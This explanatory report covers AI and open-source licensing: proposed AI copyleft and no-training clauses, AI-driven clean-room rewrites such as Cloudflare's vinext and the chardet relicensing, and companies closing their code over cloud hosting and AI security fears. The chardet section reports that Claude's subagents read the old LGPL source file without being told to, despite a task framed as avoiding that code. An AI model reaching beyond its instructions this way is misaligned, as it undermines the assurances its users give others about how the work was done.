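*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would extend the obligations on training code to the generative models trained on it. Several outlets reported the proposal in June 2026, a year after the researchers circulated a draft. Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI* explains that a developer who used code under this licence would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data. The researchers hope this would discourage "open washing", in which companies call a model open while keeping most of it secret.

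The proposal's conditions depend on training, so it avoids the question of who receives a copy. But the researchers accept that it works only if training is not fair use. They also acknowledge that open models are easier to misuse. Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы*, gives the example of phishing emails and explains that the researchers want regulation alongside the licence, such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reported that there was no final licence text.

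A developer could also avoid the licence by leaving the code out of its training data. No company would publish its whole dataset to gain Lind's 400 tokens. One might if thousands of essential libraries used the licence, but their authors would have to adopt it before then, and few would gain anything by going first. Authors whose libraries depend on GPL code would also have to check that the new terms were compatible, since the GPL forbids further restrictions.

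Remind, a calendar program under version 2 of the GPL, shows how hard it is to add an AI term to an existing licence. Its author, Dianne Skoll, wrote in the README that nobody could train on the code unless they released all of the model's output under the same licence, because "anything that the model produces is a derived product of Remind". This claimed far more than copyright allows, since it would have covered even an unrelated game written by a model trained on Remind.

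On 20 February 2026 rfontana argued on LWN that the note probably made Remind's licence different from the ordinary GPL, and possibly not free. Another reader, epa, suggested different wording, and Skoll adopted it within 40 minutes. The new note said it was unsettled whether a model trained on Remind is a derivative work, but that if it is, and fair use doesn't apply, people may distribute the model only under the GPL. This accurately describes the GPL's existing effect, so it adds nothing to the licence. Skoll said the aim was to discourage "copyleft washing", in which someone passes copyleft code through a model and gets similar code without the conditions.

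Auditable Commercial License (2026), a template from the Estonian company MarketAlly, takes the opposite approach and, in section 2.3, forbids using the code as AI training data. Customers may read, run and modify the code internally, but not redistribute it or offer it as a hosted service. The training ban depends on what the customer knows, contains a safe harbour for ordinary use of AI tools, and requires customers to pass the restriction on to their AI vendors. If an engineer at a bank opens the licensed code in an AI assistant, the safe harbour is meant to protect the engineer, but the bank must make sure its contract with the vendor rules out training.

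MarketAlly says the licence is not open source. Each version converts to Apache 2.0 four years after release, or sooner if the vendor disappears, and the ban then ends.

| Terms | When they apply | What they require | Open source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Copyleft AI licence | Someone trains a model on the code | Disclosure of the architecture and training data | Unclear without a final text |
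| Remind, first note | Someone trains a model on the code | All of the model's output under GPL v2 | Doubtful |
| Remind, reworded note | Someone distributes a model that is a derivative work, outside fair use | The model under GPL v2 | Yes |
| Auditable Commercial License | A customer knowingly uses the code for training | No training at all | No |

### Why a training ban is not open source

The Open Source Definition, the OSI's list of ten criteria for licences, does not allow a licence to restrict a program's use in any "field of endeavor". For example, a licence may not stop a program "from being used in a business, or from being used for genetic research". Training a model is a use of the code in a particular field, so a licence that forbids it does not meet the definition, even if the author objects to that use.

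Copyleft licences can qualify as open source because they attach conditions instead of banning a use. A web company may use AGPL code for any purpose, provided it shares its changes with its users. A training ban gives an AI company no way to train on the code and still comply. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence is closer to the AGPL, and the OSI might accept it if an ordinary developer could meet its conditions. Skoll's first note is harder to defend because it placed terms on output that may contain none of Remind's code.

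The FSF's definition of free software leads to a similar result. It includes the freedom to study a program, and the LWN reader rgmoore argued that training is a way of studying it. NYKevin, another reader, added that the freedom belongs to the person doing the training, not to the model. A blanket ban on training would prevent someone from training a small model on a single GPL project and sharing its output under the GPL, which few free-software authors would want to stop. NYKevin left open whether a narrower restriction could work. The FSF has also rejected licences that forbid harmful uses such as surveillance, and considers such licences unethical and nonfree, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

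Authors can still ban training if they give up the open-source label. But if they add the ban to the GPL, they can't count on it being enforceable. Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses* quotes the FSF's position that such restrictions are incompatible with its licences, and that users have had the right to delete them since 2007. Courts may disagree when the original author added the restriction. In *Neo4j v. PureThink* (2020), a federal court in California read the AGPL's equivalent clause as limiting people who pass a program on, not the copyright holder who first licensed it. Version 2 of the GPL, which Remind uses, has no deletion clause.

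A no-training clause also affects people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Linux distributions such as Debian, whose guidelines also forbid licences from restricting fields of endeavour, would not accept the program as free software, and other projects might stop using it. In *Keeping the Internet Human*, Hollich (2026) advises authors who use Creative Commons licences that restrictive terms make a work less useful to human readers while doing little to prevent AI use.

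### Could an author enforce these terms?

The author first has to find out that a developer trained on the code. Debian points out that without the original training data, nobody can check whether a model used GPL code. An author can instead hide a marker in the code. If Lind placed eight random letters after a distinctive phrase in her repository, a model that had never seen them would have about one chance in 209 billion of guessing them. But models rarely memorise text that appears only once, and if she repeated the marker across many identical files, the developer's deduplication would probably remove the duplicates.

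A successful marker would prove that her text was in the training data, but not that the developer took it from her repository. The text might have come from a fork whose owner had deleted the licence. That would not excuse the developer under copyright law. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that relying in good faith on an invalid licence is no defence. But the deleted licence could defeat a claim under the Auditable Commercial License, because that licence's ban on training depends on knowledge.

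If the training is fair use, Lind can't use copyright to enforce any of these terms against the developer, and she can object only to copies in the output or in a published dataset. If the training is not fair use, her licence may still permit it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* argues that most Creative Commons licences permit everything involved in training unless another term restricts it. The same reasoning applies to the GPL, which lets people copy and modify a program privately without conditions.

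That leaves contract law. Whitacre and Zee (2026), in *Fair Source Software in the AI age*, argue that a software licence is also a contract, so a company can enforce it even when a copyright claim fails. They work for Sentry, which sells software under a source-available licence, and they acknowledge that the broad permissions in open-source licences make such claims harder. They maintain that users agree to Sentry's licence when they access the source code. Agreement by access is a weak basis for suing a model developer whose software downloaded a public repository without anyone clicking "accept". A contract claim is much stronger against a customer who signed, the situation the Auditable Commercial License addresses.

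The answer could be different outside the United States. *Curious about derived works and AI* (Sado, 2024) describes Japanese law as allowing training even on commercial software unless a contract forbids it, so a no-training clause in a signed contract might bind developers there. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) studies the question for the EU, where opting out of the text and data mining exception makes the developer rely on the licence again. Copyleft terms can then still apply, without the licence banning a field of use. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) describes Really Simple Licensing, a website standard that lets rights holders prohibit AI use in machine-readable form, though authors on GitHub would have the same trouble with it as with robots.txt.

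The cost of a lawsuit may matter more than any of these legal points. In the LWN discussion, the reader farnz predicted that large media companies would negotiate deals with AI vendors, while free-software authors would have to find and sue infringers one at a time. Few free-software authors have enforced their licences in court, even against companies that shipped plain copies of their code.

No court is known to have enforced a no-training clause or an AI copyleft term against a model developer, though a private settlement might leave no public record. DigiconAsia reported in June 2026 that courts had not yet decided whether a model can be a derivative work of its training data. The contract claims against Copilot's makers are the closest test of an open-source licence, but they mainly concern missing notices, and a win for the programmers would not establish that copyleft applies to a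 model.

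## Can an AI rewrite free code from its licence?

A company that dislikes a program's licence can write its own version of the program. It can probably have an AI agent write it, as long as the new code contains none of the original's protected expression, but no court has ruled on such a rewrite.

### Why clean-room copies are legal

In 1982 several companies wanted to sell computers that could run IBM PC software. They needed their own version of IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine and controls its basic hardware. According to Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* (2026), Columbia Data Products had one team examine IBM's BIOS and describe what a compatible version had to do. Another team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from that description. Compaq did the same, according to Willison's *Can coding agents relicense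 open source through a “clean room” implementation* (2026).

The description can pass freely between the teams because it covers only what the program does. Only copying infringes, so a programmer who independently writes something similar to existing code has a complete defence. Authors rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two programs are too alike for coincidence. A programmer who never saw the original has a good answer to the claim of access.

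Courts don't require a clean room, but it can provide valuable evidence. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a programmer brought source code from Computer Associates to his new employer, Altai, and used it for about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the program from a description of the services it had to provide. Altai still had to pay damages for the first version, but the Second Circuit held that the rewritten one did not infringe.

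Copying can also be unintentional. In 1976 a federal judge held that George Harrison had infringed an earlier song when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", even though he had copied it subconsciously. A maintainer who rewrites a program after working on it for years runs a similar risk, and so does someone who rewrites it using a model that has memorised it.

### What an agent changes

A clean-room rewrite used to take several teams weeks or months, and Willison notes that coding agents can do a version of this in hours. The effort required helped to protect copyleft. The Python developer Armin Ronacher argues that licences like the GPL depend on the difficulty of rewriting code as well as on copyright. He has started writing a replacement for readline, a library for editing typed commands, because it is licensed under the GPL.

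Agents work quickly partly because many projects publish a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. One of Lind's tests might check that her function turns "3 March 2016" into "2016-03-03". An agent can run the tests and revise its code until they all pass. According to Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, a thorough suite is enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch, even in another programming language. Copyright protects the tests as written code, but the finished program doesn't have to include them.

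The developer behind jmmv.dev, who long preferred permissive licences, is considering the AGPL as protection against AI-built forks. The AGPL would not stop clones written in new code.

Agents also make it hard to keep the "clean" team from seeing the original code, because a model trained on public code has probably processed the program it is replacing. In *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026), the FSF's executive director, Zoë Kooyman, says there is "nothing 'clean' about a Large Language Model which has ingested the code". A database consultancy's post, *You never actually own a project*, compares the model to a programmer watching the original through a one-way mirror.

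This objection establishes access, but an author must also prove copying. Ding and colleagues found that some models' code overlapped heavily with the original projects, while other models' code overlapped little. So neither starting an agent in an empty folder nor training its model on the original determines whether the new code is a copy.

### How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites. Its developer, Vercel, makes money by hosting sites built with it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that Next.js packages finished sites in an undocumented format that suits Vercel's hosting and makes them awkward for rivals to host. In February 2026 Cloudflare, a rival host, released a replacement called vinext. It supports 94% of Next.js's API, the functions and conventions that a site's own code relies on.

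In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, the Cloudflare engineering manager Steve Faulkner reports that he directed the work alone and spent about $1,100 on Claude. He planned the design with Claude for a couple of hours, then assigned it one feature at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests, and when a test failed, it received the error and tried again. The result has about 67,000 lines, compared with 194,000 in the core of Next.js.

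Cloudflare did not use a clean room. Faulkner's team ported tests directly from the Next.js suite, with attribution, and he sometimes saw the model look inside Next.js to track down a bug. He also credits the amount of Next.js documentation and discussion in the training data. He does not report how similar the two programs are.

However, Next.js has an MIT licence, so Cloudflare could have copied all of it as long as it kept the licence notice. The episode is evidence that rewriting has become cheap, but Cloudflare had no copyleft terms to avoid when it made vinext. Cloudflare's later *Introducing EmDash* is more relevant to the licensing question. EmDash aims to match the functions of WordPress, which is under the GPL. Cloudflare says it used no WordPress code and could therefore choose the MIT licence.

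Many of the objections to vinext concerned fairness. O'Nolan (2026), who founded the open-source publishing platform Ghost, asks in *Open Source in the age of AI* whether software licences still mean anything if a competitor can do this. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that better documentation and tests make a project easier to clone. Faulkner agrees that the Next.js team's work made vinext possible and thanks them for it.

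Other critics questioned the quality of the clone. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posting as rauchg, announced that his company had found seven security vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. He had an obvious interest in publicising them, but *vinext* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, gives a plausible reason for such flaws. Most of the tests that guided the model checked that features worked, and vulnerabilities tend to occur in situations that such tests don't cover. Cloudflare described vinext as experimental, and the customer it cited as using vinext in production was running a beta site.

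### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library that works out a text's character encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim translated Mozilla's code into Python by hand and released the result under the LGPL in 2006. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. Blanchard says that people download it more than 130 million times a month and that the LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library in 2015.

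In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He had rewritten it with Claude in five days, and it was 41 times faster than the previous version. Within two days Pilgrim reappeared to object that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In the complaint reproduced by Willison, he argued that they had "ample exposure" to the old code and that "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

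Blanchard conceded that he had not used a clean room, since he had known the code for more than a decade. He replied that a clean room is only one way to make sure new code isn't a derivative, and that he could measure the result to show that his code wasn't one. He had started Claude in an empty repository, without the old source code, and told it not to use any LGPL or GPL code.

He later published the transcripts, which record that Claude did read parts of the old code:

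- At Blanchard's request, Claude used `charsets.py` to match the previous version's grouping of encodings by era.
- Also at his request, it consulted `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` when preparing data for the new detector.
- It read `__init__.py` to check the names and parameters of functions.
- Claude's subagents, helper agents that it starts for smaller tasks, read all of `universaldetector.py` without being told to.

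Claude's reading of `universaldetector.py` is the most awkward for Blanchard, because the file contains design ideas that came from Mozilla. Claude read it two days after finishing the detection code, while adding support for old parameters. Blanchard counts 510 of the file's 567 lines as his own and 32 as Pilgrim's. But he used `git blame`, which credits each line to the last person who changed it, so some of the lines credited to him may be Pilgrim's with small edits.

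Claude had also trained on chardet. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library from memory, it explained the main design in detail but got a formula wrong, left out several components and invented names that don't occur in the code.

To measure similarity, he used JPlag, a plagiarism checker that ignores formatting and the names of variables.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
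|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Average similarity can be misleading. Version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code but averaged only 3.30% similarity to 5.2.0 because Blanchard had added so much other code. The highest similarity is more informative, and for 7.0.0 it was 1.30%. The 47 matching tokens came from import statements, the setup of a command-line tool and a false match between unrelated lists. Another checker, which uses Winnowing, found more overlap in a few files, including a method of counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings.

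Low similarity scores don't settle whether the new chardet is a derivative of the old one. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a model can easily rewrite code in a style that similarity checkers treat as new. If a model had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the text would barely match, yet most people would still call the result a derivative. Blanchard's stronger evidence is that the two versions have different designs. The old version ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own running confidence score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that progressively rule out encodings.

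Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, sees no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because nobody has identified any protected material in it from the old one. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. *You never actually own a project* objects that dozens of contributors never agreed to the change of licence. Blanchard would need their consent to relicense their code, but not to license a program that contains none of it.

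Some of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the name chardet. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the library's value lay in the trust its name had built up and that he had no right to relicense the name. Blanchard kept it so that users would get a faster version automatically, but a routine update could then also change the licence of a library they already used. Meeker treats the name as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard, after many years as maintainer, may effectively control it.

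### How a court would compare the programs

Suppose Lind had published her whole 2,000-line date library under the LGPL. A company asks an agent for an MIT-licensed replacement that works with existing programs, and the agent writes 900 lines. A plagiarism checker reports 1% similarity, and Lind sues.

She could easily prove access, because her code was public, the model probably trained on it, and the agent's logs might list the files it opened. But the LGPL lets anyone read the source. Strong evidence of access also doesn't reduce the similarity she must prove, at least in the Ninth Circuit, which abandoned its contrary rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020).

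She would then have to prove substantial similarity, probably under the method from *Altai*. The judge first describes Lind's program at several levels of detail, from its overall purpose to individual lines. At each level, the judge filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, facts, standard techniques and choices required by the task. Only what remains is compared with the new program.

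| What the two programs share | Does it survive filtering? |
|---|---|
| Converting dates into one format | No, this is the program's function |
| Month names and the leap-year rule | No, these are facts |
| Names and parameters of public functions | Doubtful, and copying them for compatibility may be fair use, as in *Google v. Oracle* |
| The order in which they try 11 date formats | Only if Lind had a real choice |
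| The division of the work into 30 internal functions | Possibly, if other divisions would work as well |
| Comments with the same wording | Usually yes |

Eleven formats can be put in 39,916,800 different orders, so if every order worked equally well, finding the same one in both programs would probably not be a coincidence. But if the program has to try precise formats before ambiguous ones, most orders would give wrong dates, and the match would be much weaker evidence of copying. A shared bug usually suggests copying too, but if one of Lind's tests recorded the wrong answer, any program that passed it would repeat her mistake.

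The agent's method affects what remains after filtering. If it worked only from the documentation and tests, the overlap would probably consist of function names and facts, and Lind would lose. If it opened her 30 internal functions and rewrote each one in a different style, the checker could still report 1%, but the new library might keep the way she divided the work among functions and the order of her steps, which would give her a real claim. If she won, the company would need her permission to distribute the library, and the LGPL grants it only on its own terms.

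Chardet 7.0.0 would probably pass this test, even though the evidence of access is overwhelming. Blanchard compared it with encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM and found that they use many of the same steps, which suggests that the task requires them. Pilgrim would also have to find his own expression in the new code, not expression that Mozilla or later contributors wrote.

Blanchard's precedents are less convincing than his measurements. He cites *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), in which the Ninth Circuit excused a company that had copied Sony's PlayStation code while developing a competing product. That case concerned temporary copies made to study the code, and Sony did not claim that the finished product contained its code. The ruling therefore doesn't help decide whether a rewrite has kept protected parts of the original.

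The result also depends on the model. Blanchard's account refers to Claude Opus 4.6, which showed no sign of heavy copying in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The newer Opus 4.8 showed signs of it on some tasks, so a maintainer who repeated his process with a different model couldn't assume the output would be as original.

### A service that strips licences

In *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, a talk at the FOSDEM developer conference, Ayrey and Nolan say they became interested in AI rewriting because of MongoDB, a database company. They say the company used an AI agent in 2025 to recreate thousands of lines from a copyleft project, released the result under the Apache licence and left the prompts in the repository.

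They then built malus.sh, a website that offers to rewrite any open-source project and remove its attribution and copyleft conditions. According to 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, the site is satire, but it belongs to a real company that charges customers and delivers the code. Nolan explained, in a quote on Slashdot, that developers would have dismissed a site that was only a joke. The service imitates the 1982 clean rooms, with AI in place of the engineers.

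Meeker thought the site was a hoax when she wrote *Malus*, but her commercial objection also applies to a working service. A company that rewrites a library has to maintain its version alone, without the original project's fixes. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private fork costs an average of $258,000 in labour per release cycle. That cost is a good reason not to rewrite the Linux kernel, but it matters much less for a small library that rarely changes. The estimate may also be too high for companies whose AI agents do much of the maintenance.

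Meeker thinks the companies most at risk are those that sell exceptions to the GPL, as Artifex does with Ghostscript. If a rewrite costs thousands of dollars, few customers will pay much more than that for an exception.

Malus customers may also be liable for any copied code they ship, whatever the seller promised. The OECD's *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns* lists Malus as an incident that violated intellectual property rights. But an AI system generated that entry, which includes no comparison of rewritten code with its original to support the claim.

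### Who owns the new code?

Even if an AI rewrite is lawful, its maker may have no copyright in it to license, because copyright generally requires a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed this for American law in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone, even after many revisions, don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still own the copyright in what they write themselves and in their creative changes to the output or arrangement of it.

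Blanchard wrote the requirements and reviewed all the code, but Claude generated it. He may own the design documents and perhaps some of the arrangement, while much of the code belongs to nobody. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) raises the possibility that the new MIT licence is therefore moot. Blanchard later switched to 0BSD, which doesn't require people to keep a notice, so he no longer relies on a condition he might not be able to enforce.

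This does him little harm, since he wanted people to use the code freely. An author who wants copyleft on an AI-written program has a bigger problem, because anyone could take the unprotected parts and sell them in a closed product. In the comments under Corbet's article, dskoll notes that someone could also take a public-domain chardet, add new LGPL code and release the combination under the LGPL. Others could still extract the public-domain parts and use them freely.

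Companies that use AI to avoid copyleft also can't be sure that copyright protects their rewritten code. Faulkner says AI wrote almost every line of vinext, so Vercel might be free to copy most of it without crediting Cloudflare. A business that keeps its rewritten code private can still protect it as a trade secret, but once it publishes the code, copyright may not stop a competitor from copying it. If the business tried to register its copyright to sue, the Copyright Office would require it to disclose and exclude any substantial AI-generated material.

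## Which companies have closed their source code, and why?

Database companies were restricting their licences years before an AI agent could rebuild a program in a week. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis did so mainly to stop cloud providers from selling their software as a hosted service. Cockroach Labs and ScyllaDB had other commercial reasons, and all five kept their database code public. The organisations that withdrew code because of AI in 2026 mostly feared that attackers could use models to find security flaws. Companies have responded to the fear of cloning in opposite ways, and one database company replaced its source-available licence with an open-source one because of it. The clearest case of closing source code over AI training is that of a single developer who maintains small libraries, and no database vendor appears to have done the same.

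### Databases and the cloud providers

Most businesses would rather pay someone to run a database than install it, back it up and repair it themselves. Large cloud providers already have the machines and the customers, so they can take an open-source database and sell it as a service without paying its developer. They couldn't do the same with Lind's 40-line function, because nobody would pay to have it hosted.

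MongoDB had used the AGPL. Section 13 of the AGPL requires a service provider to offer its customers the source code only if the provider has modified the program, though many people expect the licence to cover unmodified copies too. In October 2018 MongoDB replaced the AGPL with its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL).

Elastic followed in January 2021, replacing the Apache licence on its search software, Elasticsearch, with a choice between the SSPL and its own Elastic License. Amazon had sold a hosted version of Elasticsearch since 2015, and Elastic complained that Amazon's use of the name confused customers. In 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, to the Business Source License (BSL). In March 2024 Redis, whose database keeps data in memory for speed, replaced its BSD licence with a choice between the SSPL and another source-available licence.

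Developers disagree about how much sympathy these companies deserve. randogoth (2026), in *Free, Not Open*, points out that letting other companies build competing hosted services was "kind of the whole point" of the old licences. McDermott (2026), who runs the database company Antfly, is more sympathetic, and says in *How Antfly learned to stop worrying and love Apache 2.0* that it is hard to watch someone else make money from years of your work.

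A company can't withdraw the licence on versions it has already released. It can put new terms on later versions, but only if it has the right to use everything outsiders contributed. Permissive licences give that right to anyone who keeps the notices, so Redis could include years of volunteers' code in a source-available release. Under a copyleft licence, the company normally needs its contributors to sign an agreement that gives it broader rights. Competitors can still develop the last open-source version under a new name.

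### How the SSPL and the BSL work

The SSPL is a modified GPL with a much broader condition for hosted services. Anyone who offers the program's functions to others as a service must publish the "Service Source Code", even if they have not changed the program. That code includes the software they use for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, so that a user could run the same service.

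Suppose a hosting company runs an unmodified copy of MongoDB for 500 customers and has written its own tools to create databases, watch for failures and make backups. It could keep those tools private under the AGPL, but the SSPL requires it to publish them under the SSPL too. Its service probably also depends on software such as the Linux kernel, which it has no right to put under the SSPL. On a literal reading, compliance may therefore be impossible, and in practice the company has to buy a commercial licence from MongoDB or stop offering the service. An online shop that stores its orders in MongoDB has no such duty, because it doesn't offer MongoDB to its customers as a service.

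MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve the SSPL but withdrew the request in 2019. The OSI later said that the SSPL was not an open-source licence because it restricts a field of endeavour. Bans on AI training fail the same criterion. MongoDB could argue that the SSPL, like the AGPL, only attaches a condition, but few hosting companies could meet that condition.

Under the BSL, which the database company MariaDB created, each version of a program becomes open source on a date its publisher chooses, at most four years after release. Until then, anyone can copy, change and share the code, but can use it only for non-production purposes such as testing. The publisher can permit some production uses by adding an "Additional Use Grant". Cockroach Labs used the BSL for its database, CockroachDB, from 2019 and allowed every use except selling the database as a commercial service.

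If a company released version 5 under a four-year BSL on 1 June 2024, anyone could host it commercially from 1 June 2028. By then customers would probably want version 9, and each security fix released in the meantime would have its own four-year wait. A competitor that relied on versions whose restrictions had expired would always be selling software at least four years old.

Both licences leave the source code public, so a company could still copy the code of MongoDB, Elasticsearch or Redis to train a model. Even if fair use did not cover training, the BSL might allow it, because the licence permits copying and adapting for non-production purposes and nobody has tested whether training counts as production.

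### Why Elastic and Redis returned to open source

The new licences stopped cloud providers from hosting new versions but didn't turn them into paying customers. In January 2019, within three months of MongoDB's licence change, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database that accepts the same commands as MongoDB but doesn't use its code. Amazon did this without AI agents, but it needed a large engineering team.

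For Elasticsearch and Redis, it was easier to copy the last open-source version. Amazon copied the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch and developed it as OpenSearch. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, which began as a copy of the last BSD-licensed version of Redis. Terraform's users made a similar copy called OpenTofu.

In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL to the licences that users can choose from, and Redis did the same in May 2025. Both are open source again, although users can still choose the source-available licences. Returning carried little risk because Amazon and Google had invested in their own versions and had little reason to switch back.

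On the day of the Redis announcement, a reader on LWN (2025) welcomed the decision, believing that the AGPL would still block cloud providers. An LWN editor disagreed, noting that Amazon and Microsoft appeared to offer hosted versions of Grafana, a dashboard program under the AGPL. The editor is right that the licence does not block cloud providers, which is why it had failed to satisfy MongoDB. The AGPL does let Elastic and Redis call their software open source. It may also bring in some revenue, since many large companies avoid AGPL code and might pay for other terms.

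The return to open source did not bring everyone back. ArcadeDB, which sells a competing database and benefits if people distrust its rivals, says that the forks are thriving and that the contributors have moved on. A fork does make it harder to win users back. A business that switched from Redis to Valkey in 2024 has a working system under a permissive licence and gains little from switching again.

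### Restrictions that cloud providers don't explain

Locati (2024) criticises CockroachDB, ScyllaDB and Redis, and writes that companies always give nearly the same justification, that they need to protect themselves from cloud providers. He thinks all three broke a promise, because users and contributors adopted them on the understanding that later versions would be open too. People who use free software still invest in learning it, and would have to invest again to replace it.

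The justification fits Redis but not CockroachDB's 2024 licence change, because the BSL had already barred cloud providers from reselling CockroachDB for five years. In August 2024 Cockroach Labs announced that it would drop the BSL for a proprietary licence that requires companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue to pay even to run the database on their own machines. The change affected large companies that had used the free version. Runtime's *Cloudflare's security roots; Nvidia eyes storage* reports that one customer, the computer maker Oxide, decided to maintain an older version itself to preserve its investment in the open-source software.

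ScyllaDB gave a different reason: it said it wanted to concentrate on a single product. It had published one version of its database under the AGPL and sold a closed version with more features. In December 2024 it announced that it would stop developing the AGPL version, publish the paid version's code under a source-available licence, and let smaller users run it for free. Users lost the open-source version, but more of ScyllaDB's code became visible than before.

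Sourcegraph, which makes a code search tool, made its main repository private in August 2024, having already dropped the Apache licence for most of that code in 2023. According to DevClass' *Sourcegraph makes core repository private*, Sourcegraph's co-founder Quinn Slack said that working in public meant "extra work and risk". He did not give AI training as a reason. The DevClass reporter added that AI models train on public code, so having less of it is bad for coding assistants, including Sourcegraph's own, Cody, whose code stayed public under the Apache licence.

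### Fear of AI attackers

Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, had published its code under the AGPL for most of its five years. *Cal.com Went Closed Source and Nobody Bought the Excuse* (Sharma, 2026) counts 947 contributors. On 14 April 2026 the company announced that it would close its source. Pumfleet gave "one simple reason: security" in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*.

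Pumfleet, a co-founder, argued that finding a flaw in a program used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, so many flaws went unnoticed, but that now anyone can have a model search a public codebase systematically. He compared publishing the source to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He also wrote that each of the new AI security products found different flaws, so the company couldn't be sure that any of them had found everything. As an example of the danger, he cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in "the BSD kernel". It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, points out that the flaw was in OpenBSD, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found it, and that the developers had since fixed it.

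Pumfleet did not mention AI training, credit or cloning. The company also released Cal.diy, an edition for hobbyists, under the permissive MIT licence, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep its work out of training data or competitors' products.

Cal.diy also reveals a weakness in the security argument. Pumfleet says that the code running on Cal.com's servers had "significantly diverged" from the public version, and that the company had rewritten the parts that log users in and handle their data. It's FOSS also says that the public repository and the live service were already fairly different before the announcement. The public code was therefore a poor guide to the live service for attackers, and the decision mainly protects newer code that Cal.com would otherwise have had to publish. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* says that Cal.diy looks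 like "crippleware", a deliberately limited edition, though its reporter had not tried it. The article also expresses doubt that hiding the code will stop attackers.

Other companies facing the same threat kept their code open. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, titled its response "Discourse is Not Going Closed Source". One reader there complained that closing the code leaves its existing flaws in place and stops outsiders from helping to find them.

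On 29 April, two weeks after Cal.com's announcement, NHS England, which runs the English health service, ordered a much larger withdrawal of open code. Its guidance note SDLC-8 required repositories to be private unless they had an explicit exception. Neowin's *Is this the end* reports that the deadline was 11 May. NHS England is a public body with no software to sell, and its own service standard calls for new code to be open and reusable.

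The note referred to AI models capable of "large-scale code ingestion, inference, and reasoning". NHS England was worried about models reading its code to find weaknesses, rather than training on it. According to Patient Safety Learning, a charity that relayed a report by the *Health Service Journal*, researchers with access to Mythos had warned the NHS about vulnerabilities in open-source software that it used. One of those researchers said that restricting access to the code "will not improve security". Much of the software covered by the warning was written by other people, who would continue to publish it.

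Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the NHS's digital unit, NHSX, made the fullest case against the decision in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (shkspr.mobi, 2026). He argued that most of the repositories held data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs that could not realistically cause a security incident. The NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which millions of people installed, and Eden says this caused no security incidents. He also helped back up every NHS repository, and their licences allow people to publish the copies.

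One supporter of NHS England's move away from open source told Digital Health that the move would be in the interests of patient safety and national security (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026).

OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a guest article published by a foundation that works on open-source security, gives estimates ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850 repositories closed by 17 May. On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for British public services, published guidance reaffirming openness as the default, but NHS England continued to close repositories. Näder (2026), writing for the Free Software Foundation Europe in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found in November that at least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start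 of September. About a third of these organisations' repositories had gone since May, including code for vaccination services and health statistics. The count may include repositories moved or deleted for ordinary reasons, but routine tidying is unlikely to explain the loss of a third.

### Fear of cloning

In February 2026, after Cloudflare had rebuilt Next.js with Claude and many of the project's own tests, a joke proposal to move tldraw's tests to a private repository appeared in the drawing library's public repository. Willison reported it as a real response to AI cloning, and the story spread as an example of companies hiding their tests. He later acknowledged that it was a joke. Another joke from tldraw proposed translating the source code into Traditional Chinese, on the grounds that code in English was too easy for agents to copy.

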